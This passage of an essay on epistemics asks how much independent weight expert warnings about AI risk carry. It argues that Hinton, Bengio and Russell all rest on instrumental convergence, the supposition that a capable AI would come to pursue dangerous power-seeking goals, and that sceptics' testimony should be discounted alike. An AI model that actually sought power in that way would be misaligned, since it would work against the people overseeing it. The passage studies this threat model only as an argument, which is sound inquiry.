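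The experts came to their concern by partly separate routes. Hinton was struck by how digital networks share what they learn, Bengio by how well GPT-4 reasoned, and Russell by the trouble with fixed objectives. But their arguments all rely on some version of instrumental convergence to get from a capable machine to a dangerous one, so if that idea is wrong, they are probably all wrong. The 1,171 employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" are even less independent, since many of them work in the same few buildings and read the same things. Some also joined their companies because they were already worried. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community.

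We should count the sceptics in the same way, because many of them also repeat a few arguments from a few well-known people. But we should discount only testimony in this way, because anyone can check Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot, or LeCun's reply to it, without knowing who funded either.
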